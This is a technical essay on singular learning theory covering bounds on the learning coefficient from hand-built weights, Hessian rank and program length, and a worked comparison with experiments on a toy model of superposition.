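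### Many inputs and outputs

Watanabe uses the shrinking-region bound to compare two ways of training a wide tanh network on the zero function. In the first, the input weights are random and fixed and only the output weights are trained, so the model is regular and λ is half the number of output weights. In the second, both layers are trained. The second has more parameters to estimate, but its average free energy is never higher than the first's, because its posterior weight is an average over input weights and the log of an average is at least the average of the logs.

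For a network with 100 inputs, 100 outputs and 10,000 hidden units, Watanabe gives a coefficient of 500,000 when the first layer is fixed and at most about 13,737 when it is trained. The first figure is half the number of output weights, which is one million. The second comes from a formula for very wide networks, and 10,000 hidden units are too few for the formula to apply.

The counting rule counts terms in order of degree until their degrees add up to the number of input weights. Here that number is one million, since each of the 10,000 hidden units has 100 input weights. Each output has 100 terms of degree one, which makes 10,000 across all outputs and leaves 990,000 for terms of higher degree. Each output also has 171,700 terms of degree three, which makes over 17 million, but the remaining 990,000 is enough for only 330,000 of them. The total is 340,000 terms, and the bound on λ is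 half that, or 170,000. Watanabe's own bound also gives 170,000 if one evaluates it without the wide-network approximation. That approximation assumes the count reaches terms of much higher degree, but the network would need more than 515,000 hidden units just to include every term of degree three.

Learning the first layer therefore lowers the proven upper bound by a factor of about three at this size, not 36. The true coefficient could be below 170,000, or even below 13,737, but this argument does not prove that it is.

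The gap also depends on the shape of the network. Suppose there are still 100 inputs and 10,000 hidden units but only one output. Zeroing the 10,000 output weights gives a bound of 5,000, and the counting rule also gives 5,000. Shrinking a unit would confine 100 input weights to free a single output weight, which loses more volume than it gains. The gap can therefore differ greatly between networks of different shapes, even if both bounds come from just setting output weights to zero.

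### Bounds from the rank of the Hessian

Everything so far bounds λ from above. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, gives a bound from below as well. Its rank r at a minimum is the number of independent directions in which the loss curves upward to second order. For a network with d parameters, Bushnaq (2024), in *The Hessian rank bounds the learning coefficient*, states the two-sided bound

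r/2 ≤ λ ≤ r/2 + (d − r)/4

The lower bound was already known, and Muta and Imaizumi (2026) prove it rigorously for analytic losses in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*. Near the minimum, a smooth change of coordinates turns the excess loss into a sum of r squares, u₁² + … + u_r², plus a remainder that depends only on the other coordinates, v. Because the remainder is never negative, any parameter setting with excess loss below ε has every uᵢ within √ε of zero. The low-loss volume is therefore at most a constant times ε^(r/2), which implies λ ≥ r/2.

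Lin (2010) proves in *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals* that when two sums of squares share no variables, the coefficient of their total is the sum of their coefficients. λ here is therefore r/2 plus the coefficient of the remainder.

The upper bound depends on how quickly the remainder can grow. The remainder has no linear or quadratic terms, and a leading cubic term would make it negative on one side of the minimum, so it rises no faster than the fourth power of the distance. If every v is below about ε^(1/4), the remainder stays below a constant times ε, so each of these d − r directions adds at most 1/4 to λ. If the fourth-order terms also vanish, the same argument lowers the bound to 1/6 per direction, but checking higher-order terms in a large network takes a lot of compute.

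Bushnaq had not found the upper bound in the literature, but Graziani (2026), in *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities*, derives a bound of the same form, (d + r)/4, from an inequality of Lin's. Graziani's version is for networks with polynomial activations, and its d excludes directions that rescale the weights without changing the function. This lowers the bound by 1/4 for each direction excluded.

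In the tanh example, neither Hessian bound helps much at the point that matters, where all weights are zero. The network has 10,000 hidden units and 20,000 parameters. At a typical setting with zero output weights, the Hessian has rank 10,000, so the bounds are 5,000 and 7,500, and the local coefficient is 5,000. When all weights are zero, the loss has no second-order terms, so the rank is zero and the bounds are 0 and 5,000, while the true value is 50.

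Measuring the rank is also difficult. Muta and Imaizumi set the weights of small GELU and ReLU networks by hand so that they computed zero, then compared the Hessian's eigenvalues with sampling estimates of λ. In the GELU networks, the number of large eigenvalues was roughly at most 2λ, but the eigenvalues decayed gradually and left no clear cutoff. The ReLU results did not clearly support the inequality, which the theorem does not guarantee for a loss with kinks. Counting a zero eigenvalue that looks positive because of numerical noise could push the lower bound, r/2, above λ, while leaving out a small positive eigenvalue only weakens the bound.

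### A lower bound must hold at every setting

The local coefficient at any setting in a region is an upper bound on the region's coefficient, but a lower bound has to hold at every setting. Muta and Imaizumi give the example of a linear network that computes zero, with five inputs, hidden layers of three and two units, and one output. Its local coefficient is 5/2 if only the first matrix is zero, 3/2 if only the second is, and 1 if only the third is. The Hessian rank gives the exact coefficient in all three cases, but calculating 5/2 at the first setting would not show that computing zero requires a coefficient of at least 5/2.

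Graziani identifies a case in which the lower bound covers the whole solution. If a polynomial network has no inactive or redundant units at any weight setting that computes the function, and its output responds to small weight changes with the largest possible rank at all those settings, then λ is exactly d/2. For one network with d = 8, he can list every such setting up to symmetry, and λ = 4. For another family, he knows some settings with that rank but not the complete list, so he can prove only λ ≤ d/2, because a single setting of lower rank inside the parameter range would bring λ below d/2.

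Such special points also occur outside neural networks. *Singular Learning Theory for Factor Analysis* (2025) finds them in a statistical model that explains correlations through one hidden factor. The learning coefficient at certain singularities of this model is lower than for a typical covariance matrix.

### Why upper bounds do not rank solutions

Suppose the learning coefficient has an upper bound of 10 for solution A and 20 for solution B. The true coefficients could be 9 and 19, or 9 and 4. To show that A is simpler, we need an upper bound on A's coefficient that lies below a lower bound on B's. It would be enough to know, for example, that A's is at most 10 and B's is at least 12.

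The Hessian gives both a lower and an upper bound on the learning coefficient, but the range between them is usually too wide to show which of two solutions has the smaller coefficient. In a network with 1,000 parameters, if the Hessian has rank 300 at solution A and rank 400 at solution B, then A's coefficient is between 150 and 325, and B's is between 200 and 350. These ranges overlap, and B's rank would have to exceed 650 before its lower bound passed A's upper bound. In a network with d parameters, B's rank would have to exceed (d + r)/2, where r is A's rank, so B would need curvature in more than half of all directions. Solutions in heavily overparameterized networks may well have curvature in far fewer.

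A good construction can narrow the range. If hand-built weights give an upper bound of 160 on A's coefficient, then A's coefficient is smaller than B's, which has a lower bound of 200. B's lower bound requires its Hessian to have rank at least 400 at every setting in the region that represents B, which is much harder to check than the rank at one setting.

Without a lower bound, a ranking that is correct in a small network can fail in a larger one, because the slack may grow with width. For example, let solution X be the zero function in the one-input tanh network, with its simple bound of H/2, and suppose a competing solution Y has a coefficient of exactly 1.5√H and a bound with no slack.

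| Hidden units H | Bound for X | True λ of X | Bound and true λ of Y | Simpler by the bounds | Actually simpler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 | X | X |
| 16 | 8 | 2 | 6 | Y | X |
| 100 | 50 | 5 | 15 | Y | X |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 50 | 150 | Y | X |

X is three times simpler than Y at every width in the table. The bounds rank them correctly at four hidden units, where one could check the order against exact values, but incorrectly from 16 onwards. So a successful check in a small network supports a ranking in a large one only if there is reason to think both bounds loosen at about the same rate as width increases.

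## Bounds from a program that solves the task

The bounds so far require someone to write down weights. For many capabilities, people can write a program but not the weights. Sorting a list takes a few lines of code, but few people could write transformer weights that sort. If a program's length gave an upper bound on λ, a programmer could bound the complexity of a solution that no network has found.

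However, a program's length is a fixed number of bits, while λ is the number of extra bits needed per halving of the excess loss. In a discussion under Bushnaq's *Proof idea* (2025), Murfet estimates that refining weights from an excess loss of ε to a smaller one of η takes about λ log₂(ε/η) bits. With λ = 10, going from 0.01 to 0.000001 takes about 133 bits, not including the bits needed to reach 0.01. To compare program length with λ directly, we need a parameter space in which programs are points.

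### Making programs continuous

*Geometry of Program Synthesis* (Clift, Murfet and Wallbridge, 2021) builds such a space from Turing machines. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. Its program is a table with a row for each combination of internal state and symbol read. Each row lists the symbol to write, the next state, and whether to move left, move right or stay. A universal Turing machine can run any such table.

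Clift and colleagues replace each entry in the table with a probability distribution over the possible entries. Whenever the universal machine looks up an entry, it draws a fresh sample from that entry's distribution. After a fixed number of steps, the probability of each answer is a polynomial in the table's probabilities, so the loss is smooth. An ordinary program is a corner of the space of these tables, where every distribution puts all its probability on one entry. Each correct program therefore has a local learning coefficient, as a setting of a network's weights does.

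With M states and N symbols, the table has MN rows. Each row has N − 1 free numbers for the symbol, M − 1 for the state and two for the direction, so the space has d = MN(M + N) dimensions.

### What a program's length bounds

Suppose that a correct program uses only M′ of the states and N′ of the symbols. The universal machine never uses the rows for other combinations, so their entries are free. Only the remaining M′N′ rows matter, and each has M + N parameters. The volume comparison for hand-built weights then gives the theorem of Clift and colleagues:

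λ ≤ ½(M + N) · c

where c is the smallest value of M′N′ among all correct programs. They call c the Kolmogorov complexity of the task. That term normally means the length of the shortest program in bits, whereas c counts rows. For the task of printing a fixed string, they note, the two agree up to a constant factor if the machine has enough time.

The theorem assumes a uniform prior, a task with one right answer per input, and at least one program in the space that computes that answer within the step limit for every input. The bound depends on the size of the space as well as the program. For a program that uses six rows, the bound is 15 with two states and three symbols but 60 with ten of each, because the symbol and state entries then have more wrong alternatives.

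The factor of ½ requires the loss to rise quadratically from its minimum, as in the result of Watanabe's that it comes from. At a corner of the space, the loss can rise linearly instead. If an essential entry is wrong with probability p, the loss is −log(1 − p), which is about p when p is small. The share of values with loss below ε is then about ε, so the exponent is 1 rather than ½. So for the model as Clift and colleagues define it, the volume comparison proves only a bound twice as large.

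*Programs as Singularities* (Murfet and Troiani, 2026) avoids the problem by mixing a small chance of a random answer into both the model and the data. The loss then rises as p², and the factor of ½ is correct. The bounds below assume this change unless otherwise noted.

Both papers use a small task called detectA, in which the machine must accept a string of A's and B's if it contains an A and reject it otherwise. The machine has two states, accept and reject, and three symbols, including a blank, so d = 30. The natural program uses all six rows, so the theorem gives a bound of 15, which is just d/2. Clift and colleagues lower the bound to ½(30 − 14) = 8 by finding a family of correct programs with 14 free directions.

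A different family gives a bound of 5. Once the machine has found an A, it can write anything and move anywhere, as long as no row takes it out of the accept state. This fixes three parameters. Making the machine accept when it first reads an A fixes one more. Until then, the machine has to stay in the reject state and move right on a B or a blank, which fixes three parameters for each symbol. In total, ten of the 30 parameters are fixed.

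Clift and colleagues also estimated λ for detectA by sampling, using the model without the added noise. Their eight estimates range from 3.2 to 8.1, all below the upper bound of 10 that the family with ten fixed parameters gives for this model. The estimates fall from 6.5–8.1 to 3.2–3.4 as the maximum input length rises from seven to ten. The exact λ cannot fall as the maximum length rises, because longer inputs only add ways to incur loss, so the trend must be estimation error. Clift and colleagues describe the estimates as rough.

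A second task, parityCheck, is to decide whether a string has equally many A's and B's. The paper's program for it, a point in a 240-dimensional space, has six states and crosses off letters in pairs. The estimated learning coefficients are about 4, no higher than for detectA. This could reflect a great deal of freedom in the program, but the sampler took only 2,000 samples per run, so the estimates are weak evidence about which task has the simpler solution.

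### Which errors change the answer

Murfet and Troiani measure how much each entry in a program matters, which the program's length does not show, by asking what happens when the universal machine misreads the program. The machine may look up the same entry several times during a run, and each lookup can go wrong separately. An error syndrome is a full record of which lookups went wrong and what the machine read instead.

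For each possible error i, the influence function gᵢ(x) counts the syndromes with exactly one error, of kind i, that produce a wrong answer on input x. It equals the rate at which the probability of a wrong answer rises as error i becomes more likely. Up to constant factors, the excess loss near a correct program is

H(w) = average over inputs x of (probability of a wrong answer on x)²

and its second derivatives are 2E[gᵢ(x)gⱼ(x)]. The rank of the Hessian is therefore the number of linearly independent influence functions. Two errors that spoil the same inputs in the same proportions count only once.

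Murfet and Troiani work this out for a detectA program that starts in the reject state over the first letter. If it reads a B it moves right, and if it reads an A it accepts and stays where it is. They run it for two steps on the inputs A, B, AB, BA, AA and BB, all equally likely. Of the 30 possible errors, 24 never change the answer on their own. The other six do:

| State and symbol read | Error | Inputs spoiled (number of single-error syndromes) |
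|---|---|---|
| Reject, blank | Switches to accept | B (1) |
| Reject, A | Stays in reject | BA (1) |
| Accept, A | Returns to reject | A (1), AB (1), AA (1) |
| Reject, B | Switches to accept | B (1), BA (1), BB (2) |
| Reject, B | Stays in place | BA (2) |
| Reject, B | Moves left | BA (1) |

If the machine misses an A at the start of the string, it is still on that A and can accept on the next step. It cannot retry on BA, because it reaches the A only on its last step.

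Three of the six errors spoil only BA, so their influence functions are multiples of one another. That leaves four independent functions, so the Hessian has rank 4. The lower bound from the previous section is half the rank, or 2.

We can tighten the bound in this case. The Hessian has two extra flat directions among the six errors, but moving along them would require one kind of error to have a negative probability to offset another. Since probabilities can't be negative, the errors cannot cancel, and each of the six must have a probability below about √ε. This gives λ ≥ 3.

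We get an upper bound by holding those six error probabilities at zero, along with the probabilities of returning from accept to reject on reading a B or a blank. The other 22 errors can then have any probability without changing an answer within two steps, so λ ≤ 4. The coefficient at this program is therefore between 3 and 4, compared with 15 from the theorem about length.

### Programs that correct their own errors

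Some programs still give the right answer after several errors. Murfet and Troiani prove a bound for them. Choose a set of d_J kinds of error and suppose that the program gives the right answer on every input whenever at most C of these errors occur. If no other errors are possible, then

λ_J ≤ d_J / (2(C + 1))

where λ_J is the learning coefficient of this restricted model.

A volume comparison shows why. If each error has probability at most r, the probability of C + 1 errors is at most a constant times r^(C+1). The loss depends on the square of this probability, so it stays below ε when r is about ε^(1/(2(C+1))). The allowed values of the d_J error probabilities then fill a volume proportional to r^(d_J), which gives the exponent in the bound.

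The restriction to chosen errors is necessary. If the machine writes the wrong state on its last step, no later step can correct it, so no program can tolerate every single error. Murfet and Troiani say explicitly that the restricted bound makes no claim about λ in the full space. A volume comparison does extend it, though, if every other parameter pays the usual ½:

λ ≤ (d − d_J)/2 + d_J / (2(C + 1))

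In the detectA example, any one of the 24 harmless errors can occur without changing the answer, so C = 1 and Murfet and Troiani obtain λ_J ≤ 24/4 = 6. Some pairs of errors change the answer. For example, if the machine writes a B over the A it has just found and then misreads the rule for a B in the accept state, it can reject the string.

The bound of 6 on λ_J is loose. Every failure in the restricted model involves a return from accept to reject on a B or a blank. Setting those two error probabilities to zero makes the other 22 harmless in any combination, so λ_J is at most 1. Extended to the full space, the formula gives 3 + 6 = 9, more than twice the direct bound of 4. The formula uses only the number of errors that a program tolerates, but much of the freedom in this program comes from entries that stop mattering once the machine has accepted.

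Error correction can make a longer program simpler, as measured by λ. Suppose that a short program has 100 parameters and that an error in any of them can spoil the answer. Each parameter adds ½ to the coefficient, for a total of 50. A longer program runs the same calculation three times and takes a majority vote, using ten extra, unprotected parameters. It fails only if two runs fail or the vote does, so each of the original parameters adds ¼ instead of ½, and the total is 25 + 5 = 30. The longer program takes more than three times as many steps, but running time doesn't affect λ if the program finishes within the limit.

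Murfet made this point in *Simple versus short* (2024), showing that an entry protected against s errors adds at most 1/(s + 2) to the coefficient. The newer bound lowers this to 1/(2(s + 1)), because the loss depends on the square of the error probability. Two programs of equal length that compute the same function can also have different coefficients if only one corrects its errors, but the coefficients need not differ. Murfet and Troiani compare their detectA program with another that erases letters as it goes, and the restricted coefficient is ½ in each for the one error they examine in both.

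It is unclear how far this carries over to neural networks. The vote works because the universal machine draws a fresh sample at every lookup, so a mistake in one run need not recur in the next. A network that reuses a slightly wrong weight makes the same mistake each time, so it would need separate copies of the calculation. *Simple versus short* suggests that backup heads, which are parts of a transformer that take over when other parts fail, may be an example. But the post leaves open whether training favours such redundancy.

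The coefficient also depends on the universal machine. Murfet and Troiani imagine one that recognises part of a program and looks up the result instead of running it. Errors in the skipped part would then have no effect, so its parameters would be free. Clift and colleagues suggest adding useful subroutines to the machine, which could lower λ and make some programs easier to learn.

### From programs to networks

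All these results concern tables of probabilities, not network weights. In *From SLT to AIT* (2025), Lucius Bushnaq of the AI interpretability company Goodfire tries to connect the two. He starts with a bound on the prediction errors of a Bayesian learner that has a uniform prior over a network's weights.

Let w* be any setting of the weights. Consider all the settings whose log-probabilities match those of w* to within ε bits on every possible input, and suppose that they fill a fraction 2^(−C) of the parameter space. Then over n data points, the learner's total expected error, in bits, is at most

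(total error of w*) + nε + C

The bound follows because the learner's probability for the observed labels is a prior-weighted average over all settings. Matching settings hold 2^(−C) of the prior weight, and each gives the labels at least 2^(−nε) times the probability that w* gives them. The other settings can only add to the average, so it is at least 2^(−C−nε) times the probability under w*. For example, if C = 500 at a tolerance of ε = 0.01 bits, then over 10,000 data points the learner does at most 600 bits worse than w*.

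Unlike Watanabe's formulas, this bound holds for any number of data points, and the inputs need not all come from one distribution. However, the settings must match w* on every input that could occur, not just on average. Bushnaq asks whether C grows like κ log₂(1/ε) in real networks, for some constant κ, and whether the sampling estimator could be adapted to measure it.

If it does, κ would not equal λ. When w* generates the labels, matching every log-probability to within ε keeps the average excess loss below about ε². The parameter settings that match this closely therefore fill a volume of at most about ε^(2λ), so κ is at least 2λ. Half of κ would be an upper bound on λ, but measuring κ for an undiscovered solution would still require w*.

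To use a program in place of w*, we need to translate between programs and weights. Bushnaq offers two conjectures about this, both for a universal machine with limited time and memory:

- **From networks to programs.** A Bayesian learner that uses programs predicts about as well as any setting of a network's weights. The extra error is at most the cost in bits of specifying those weights, plus the cost of describing the network's architecture as a program.
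- **From programs to networks.** A Bayesian learner that uses a network predicts about as well as any program. The extra error is at most the program's length, plus the cost of specifying the universal machine in the network's weights.

He expects something like the first to be true, because a program with enough time and memory can simulate a network to any desired precision. He thinks the second, which would turn a program's length into a limit on network complexity, is generally false. Many architectures cannot simulate a universal machine. His definition of a network also covers any family of functions with adjustable parameters, even polynomials, and he doubts that a uniform prior over polynomials behaves much like one over programs.

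The second conjecture might hold for a narrower class, such as recurrent networks or transformers that feed their outputs back in as inputs. These can simulate a universal machine, with some caveats, and Bushnaq at first thought this would be enough. He planned to use part of a transformer as the simulator and store the program in the rest. A shorter program would leave more storage unused, so more weights would be free to vary and the solution would fill a larger volume.

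The conjecture requires that the unused weights can take any value in the parameter space without affecting the output. Suppose each stored bit uses one ReLU neuron. A large negative bias can switch off a spare neuron, as in the embedded ReLU networks, but only while its incoming weights stay too small to overcome the bias. Bushnaq could not free the unused weights completely, so his bounds multiply the program's length by a factor greater than one.

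The factor can be large. In the discussion under *Proof idea*, Bushnaq reports a construction that uses 4.5 + 2.5D weights for each bit of the program, where D is the width of the transformer's main data channel. At a width of 1,000, a 1,000-bit program would fix about 2.5 million weights. At ½ per weight, these would add about 1.25 million to the bound on λ, not counting the simulator. If one weight per bit were enough, the same program would add only 500. Bushnaq thought he could reduce the factor to about one but had no proof.

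Without the second conjecture, a program's length alone gives no bound on λ for a real architecture. Getting a bound requires constructing the simulator and the storage in that architecture and counting the weights they use, which is the method of hand-built weights again. Even then the bound may be far too high, because a network may be able to do the task without simulating a program. Murfet argues in the same discussion that one can expect at most an inequality, with λ at or below some multiple of the program's length.

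The relevant measure of length may also depend on the architecture. Bushnaq suggests that λ is closer to program length for networks that run repeatedly, and closer to circuit size for networks that process each input in a single pass. A short program with a loop may need a large circuit, because a single-pass network has to implement each repetition separately.

### Does a function have a complexity of its own?

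The AI researcher Joar Skalse objects more generally to treating λ as a measure of how simple a function is. He considers it a type error to describe a function as having a low learning coefficient, because the same function can have a low coefficient in one architecture and a high one in another. Singular learning theory does not guarantee that solutions with low λ will seem simple to people or be simple to express in a programming language.

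His example is a model with 15 parameters that computes polynomials:

f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅

The functions 1, x, x², x³ and x⁴ all fit the single data point f(1) = 1. The constant is intuitively the simplest, but Skalse argues that x⁴ has the lowest λ because more directions in parameter space leave it unchanged.

The calculation does not support this. If x is always 1, only the sum of the five coefficients affects the loss. Changing θ₁ always changes that sum, so λ = ½ at every solution. If the inputs vary enough to determine all five coefficients, each coefficient contributes ½, whether its target is zero or one, and λ = 5/2 for all five functions. A product of several parameters near zero has the same exponent as a single parameter, as in the cross-shaped example w₁²w₂².

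The multiplicity is 11 for x⁴ and 7 for the constant, which lowers the free energy of x⁴ by 4 log log n relative to the constant, or about 10.5 at a million data points. A Bayesian learner may therefore prefer x⁴, as Skalse says, but because of its multiplicity rather than λ. His general objection still holds, because a random lookup table has a lower λ than the identity function in Lau and colleagues' w⁸ example.

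Murfet accepts that λ and Kolmogorov complexity measure different things. He says Kolmogorov complexity measures the information needed to specify a program from scratch, while λ measures the information needed to refine parameters that are already nearly right. He also agrees that the theory does not yet explain why neural networks generalise well, but he thinks it reduces much of that question to why networks have low learning coefficients on natural data.

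Another reply defends the link with simplicity for neural networks specifically. In Skalse's polynomials, the parameters have the same symmetries everywhere, whereas a network can gain extra freedom when its function becomes simpler. For example, a ReLU network might compute a piecewise linear function with several bends. If two neighbouring segments have the same slope, the bend between them disappears, which makes the function simpler to describe. The weights can then vary in ways that would shift the bend's location along the straight part, without changing the function.

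According to the same reply, Kolmogorov complexity also depends on the choice of universal machine, and only relative complexity matters in either case. Its conjecture is that the coefficients in two model classes are related by an increasing function. If so, a ranking of solutions in one architecture would hold in every other.

The conjecture can't hold for all models, because swapping the identity function and the lookup table in the w⁸ example reverses their order. It could still hold for the architectures that people use, and Skalse thinks that low λ almost certainly correlates with simplicity in neural networks. But he regards that as a further assumption, not supplied by singular learning theory, about how an architecture maps weights to functions.

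## A toy model in which every solution can be worked out beforehand

A crossover forecast can fail because its coefficients are wrong, or because the free energy formula does not hold at realistic sample sizes. With only loose bounds on λ, we cannot tell which is to blame. We can separate the two causes in Chen and colleagues' toy model of superposition, which is small enough to calculate λ exactly for its best solutions. They put the exact values into the formula, then sampled the posterior to see whether the crossover came where the formula predicted.

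### Six inputs in two dimensions

Researchers at Anthropic introduced the toy model in 2022 to study superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. In the version here, the network compresses six inputs into two numbers and is trained to reconstruct all six from them. Its output is ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where W is a 2 × 6 matrix and b is a list of six biases. Only one input, chosen at random with equal probability, is nonzero at a time, and its value is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The loss is the average squared error of the reconstruction.

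Each input i has a column Wᵢ of W, which is an arrow in the plane. When input i has the value x, output j is ReLU((Wᵢ·Wⱼ)x + bⱼ), which should equal x if j = i and zero otherwise. Two arrows at least 90° apart do not interfere, because their dot product is zero or negative and the ReLU removes it. The plane can hold four such arrows, so the network can reconstruct four inputs perfectly.

With a fifth arrow, some pair must be less than 90° apart. Negative biases can suppress the interference, but they also weaken the true signal, so the arrows have to be longer. In the best regular pentagon, each arrow has length 1.17 and each bias is −0.28. An input at full strength then produces 1.09 at its own output and 0.14 at each neighbour. In the hexagon, where the arrows are only 60° apart, the length is 1.32, the bias is −0.62, and the neighbouring outputs rise to 0.25.

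Chen and colleagues prove that several regular polygons, which they call k-gons, are critical points of the loss, where its slope is zero. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) gives a more general reason for such regularity, proving that if the features use up all of the weight matrix's capacity, they form tight frames, which are sets of arrows that cover every direction equally. A regular polygon is a tight frame, though not the only kind in the plane.

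For six inputs, Chen and colleagues catalogue 18 families of critical points, without claiming that the list is complete. Three of them matter most here:

- **The 5-gon** represents five inputs and ignores the sixth, whose output is always zero.
- **The 5⁺-gon** has the same five arrows, but its sixth output is always 1/12. This is the sixth input's average value, so it is the best constant guess.
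- **The 6-gon** represents all six inputs and has the lowest loss in the catalogue.

Ignoring an input adds 1/18, or about 0.056, to the loss, because the input is active one time in six and its square averages 1/3 when it is active. This accounts for most of the 5-gon's loss of 0.06874. Guessing the input's average value instead of zero lowers the loss by only 0.007.

### Counting the fixed parameters

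The network has 18 parameters, twelve in W and six in b. Rotating all the arrows together doesn't change their dot products, so every solution has at least one free direction. The 6-gon has only this one. The other 17 directions are fixed and each adds ½ to the coefficient, so λ = 8.5.

The 5-gon has three more free directions than the 6-gon. Its sixth bias can take any sufficiently negative value, and its sixth arrow can point anywhere if it is short enough that no unit fires by mistake. That leaves 14 fixed directions, so λ = 7. Moving to the 6-gon fixes the bias and both coordinates of the arrow, which raises λ by 3/2.

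The 5⁺-gon loses the same three freedoms without representing the sixth input, because its sixth bias must be exactly 1/12 and its sixth arrow must have length zero. The sixth output is above zero, so a longer arrow would make it vary with the other inputs. The coefficient is therefore 8.5, the same as for the 6-gon.

| Solution | Free directions | Fixed directions | λ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
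| 5-gon | 4 | 14 | 7 | 0.06874 |
| 5⁺-gon | 1 | 17 | 8.5 | 0.06180 |
| 6-gon | 1 | 17 | 8.5 | 0.04819 |

Counting directions is safe here because the loss rises quadratically along every fixed direction. Chen and colleagues confirmed this for the 5⁺-gon using the Hessian, which has 17 positive eigenvalues and one zero eigenvalue.

The count does not work for every polygon, even in this model. At a 4-gon, the second derivatives of the loss depend on the direction of approach, so with four inputs there are four candidate values for λ, from 4 to 5.5. With six inputs, Chen and colleagues have no exact value for any 4-gon and rely on sampling estimates.

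### The forecast and the experiment

The 6-gon's loss is lower than the 5-gon's by 0.02055, and its λ is higher by 1.5. The leading terms alone therefore give

n / log n = 1.5 / 0.02055 ≈ 73

and a crossover at about 445 data points.

Chen and colleagues predict about 600 because they also include the constant from the prior. With their standard normal prior, this is half the sum of the squared weights, which comes to 6.38 for the 6-gon, with its six long arrows, and 3.62 for the 5-gon with the spare arrow and bias near zero. The equation becomes

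0.02055n = 1.5 log n + 2.75

and its solution is n = 601.

To test the forecast, they sampled the posterior directly. For each sample size they generated ten datasets, and on each dataset they ran six Markov chains of 5,000 steps from random starting points. They kept every tenth step, which gave 3,000 sampled networks per dataset. They classified each network by the number of corners on the polygon around its arrows and the number of positive biases. The 5-gon was the most common solution at moderate sample sizes, and the 6-gon overtook it between 600 and 700 data points.

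A classifier that only counts corners could misclassify an irregular network as a known polygon. Chen and colleagues therefore grouped the samples by similarity and inspected the groups, which confirmed that the dominant solution changed in that range. Below about 400 data points, the samples were too scattered to classify reliably. At 4,000 data points, the chains tended to stay where they started, so the experiment could not have tested a forecast of a much later crossover.

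They also ran the experiment with fewer inputs. With four inputs, the 4-gon has zero loss and should dominate at every sample size, as it did. With five, the theory predicts a switch from the 4-gon to the 5-gon, and the samples showed one. But this is a weaker test because the 4-gon's λ is uncertain. A value of 5.5 puts the crossover at about 190 data points, and a value of 4 puts it at about 380.

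### How close the agreement really is

The match between 601 and the observed range is less exact than it looks. Chen and colleagues define the model's likelihood as proportional to exp(−½‖x − f(x)‖²), where f(x) is the reconstruction. The loss per data point in the free energy should then be half the squared error, but the losses they put into the formula are the full squared error. Halving them roughly doubles the predicted crossover:

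| Terms included | Full squared error | Half the squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Loss and λ | 445 | about 1,010 |
| Loss, λ and prior density | 601 | about 1,317 |

According to the paper's appendix, the sampler used the likelihood with the ½. If so, the correct forecast was 1,317, about twice the observed value. If the code left out the ½, 601 is the right figure to compare.

The constant is also incomplete, because it covers only the prior density at each polygon. The 5-gon's spare arrow and bias are free only within a small region, which has a prior probability of about 1.4%. If the region had a sharp edge, this would add 4.3 to the 5-gon's free energy, more than the 2.75 that the prior density adds to the 6-gon's. But the loss rises slowly outside the region, so the penalty is smaller. The loss also rises gently along the extra directions that the 6-gon fixes. In a Gaussian approximation,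 this favours the 6-gon by about another 3 in free energy.

Both corrections would make the crossover earlier, while halving the loss makes it later, so the errors may partly cancel. The experiment shows that the posterior switches between the two predicted solutions, in the predicted direction, at a sample size in the hundreds. The agreement to within about 15% is probably partly luck. With coefficients this small, the constants matter nearly as much as λ.

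### Estimated and exact coefficients

The toy model also lets us compare the sampling estimator with exact values. Chen and colleagues ran it at each polygon with 5,000 data points:

| Solution | Exact λ | Estimated λ (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| 5-gon | 7 | 7.7 (0.9) |
| 5⁺-gon | 8.5 | 9.9 (1.3) |
| 6-gon | 8.5 | 9.0 (0.6) |

All three estimates are too high, by between 6% and 17%. The errors for the 5-gon and the 6-gon are similar, so the estimated difference between their learning coefficients is 1.3 instead of 1.5, which moves the crossover given by the equation above only from 601 data points to about 540. For the 5-gon and the 5⁺-gon, the estimated difference is 2.2 instead of 1.5, which moves the crossover from about 1,590 data points to about 2,480.

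These estimates needed tuning by hand. At high-loss solutions, the sampler often escaped to a better one. Chen and colleagues chose a separate step size for each group of solutions, with the largest 100 times the smallest, and discarded the chains that escaped. When they used one setting for all the solutions, some estimates were negative, but they report that the estimates were still in the correct order.

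### Where gradient descent went instead

Chen and colleagues also trained the same model by gradient descent on 1,000 data points, starting some runs near a 4-gon and 400 others at samples from the posterior for 100 data points. The loss typically stayed level for long periods and then dropped suddenly, and the level stretches corresponded to polygons in the catalogue. One sequence went from a variant of the 4-gon to the 4⁺-gon (a square in which the model outputs a constant guess for one of the two unrepresented inputs), then to the 5-gon and finally to the 5⁺-gon.

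No run went from the 5-gon to the 6-gon. At 1,000 data points, the formula with Chen and colleagues' constants gives free energies of about 113 for the 6-gon, 121 for the 5-gon and 124 for the 5⁺-gon. Gradient descent therefore moved from the 5-gon, the second most probable of the three, to the 5⁺-gon, the least probable. The 5⁺-gon has the same λ as the 6-gon and a higher loss, so the 6-gon has the higher posterior probability once there are more than about 200 data points. Under the formula, the 5⁺-gon is not the most probable solution at any sample size.

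The shape of the loss suggests why, since gradient descent, unlike the posterior, needs a downhill path to a solution. At a typical 5-gon, the sixth unit never fires, so the loss has no slope that would make the sixth arrow grow. At the 5⁺-gon, the loss rises in every direction except rotation, so a network's loss has to increase before it can reach the 6-gon. Chen and colleagues say the direct transition may still be possible, with a low probability at each step.

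Knowing λ exactly therefore wasn't enough to predict the outcome of training, even in a network with 18 parameters. Someone who knew all the values in the table could have predicted that a Bayesian learner would reach the 6-gon, but the same prediction would have been wrong for these runs.

### The Bayesian antecedent hypothesis

Chen and colleagues propose a weaker link between the two kinds of learning. Their Bayesian antecedent hypothesis is that whenever gradient descent moves from one solution to another, the posterior switches between those two solutions at some sample size. This switch, the antecedent, is a change in which of the two is more probable, even if neither is the most probable solution overall. The hypothesis allows for Bayesian switches that training never makes, such as the one from the 5-gon to the 6-gon.

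Since a training transition lowers the loss, the main requirement is that λ rises. Murfet describes this as the only real obstruction when n is large enough. He expects a rise in λ to be hard to prove outside toy systems, but researchers can estimate both coefficients and compare them. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) calls a switch to lower loss and higher λ a Type-A transition.

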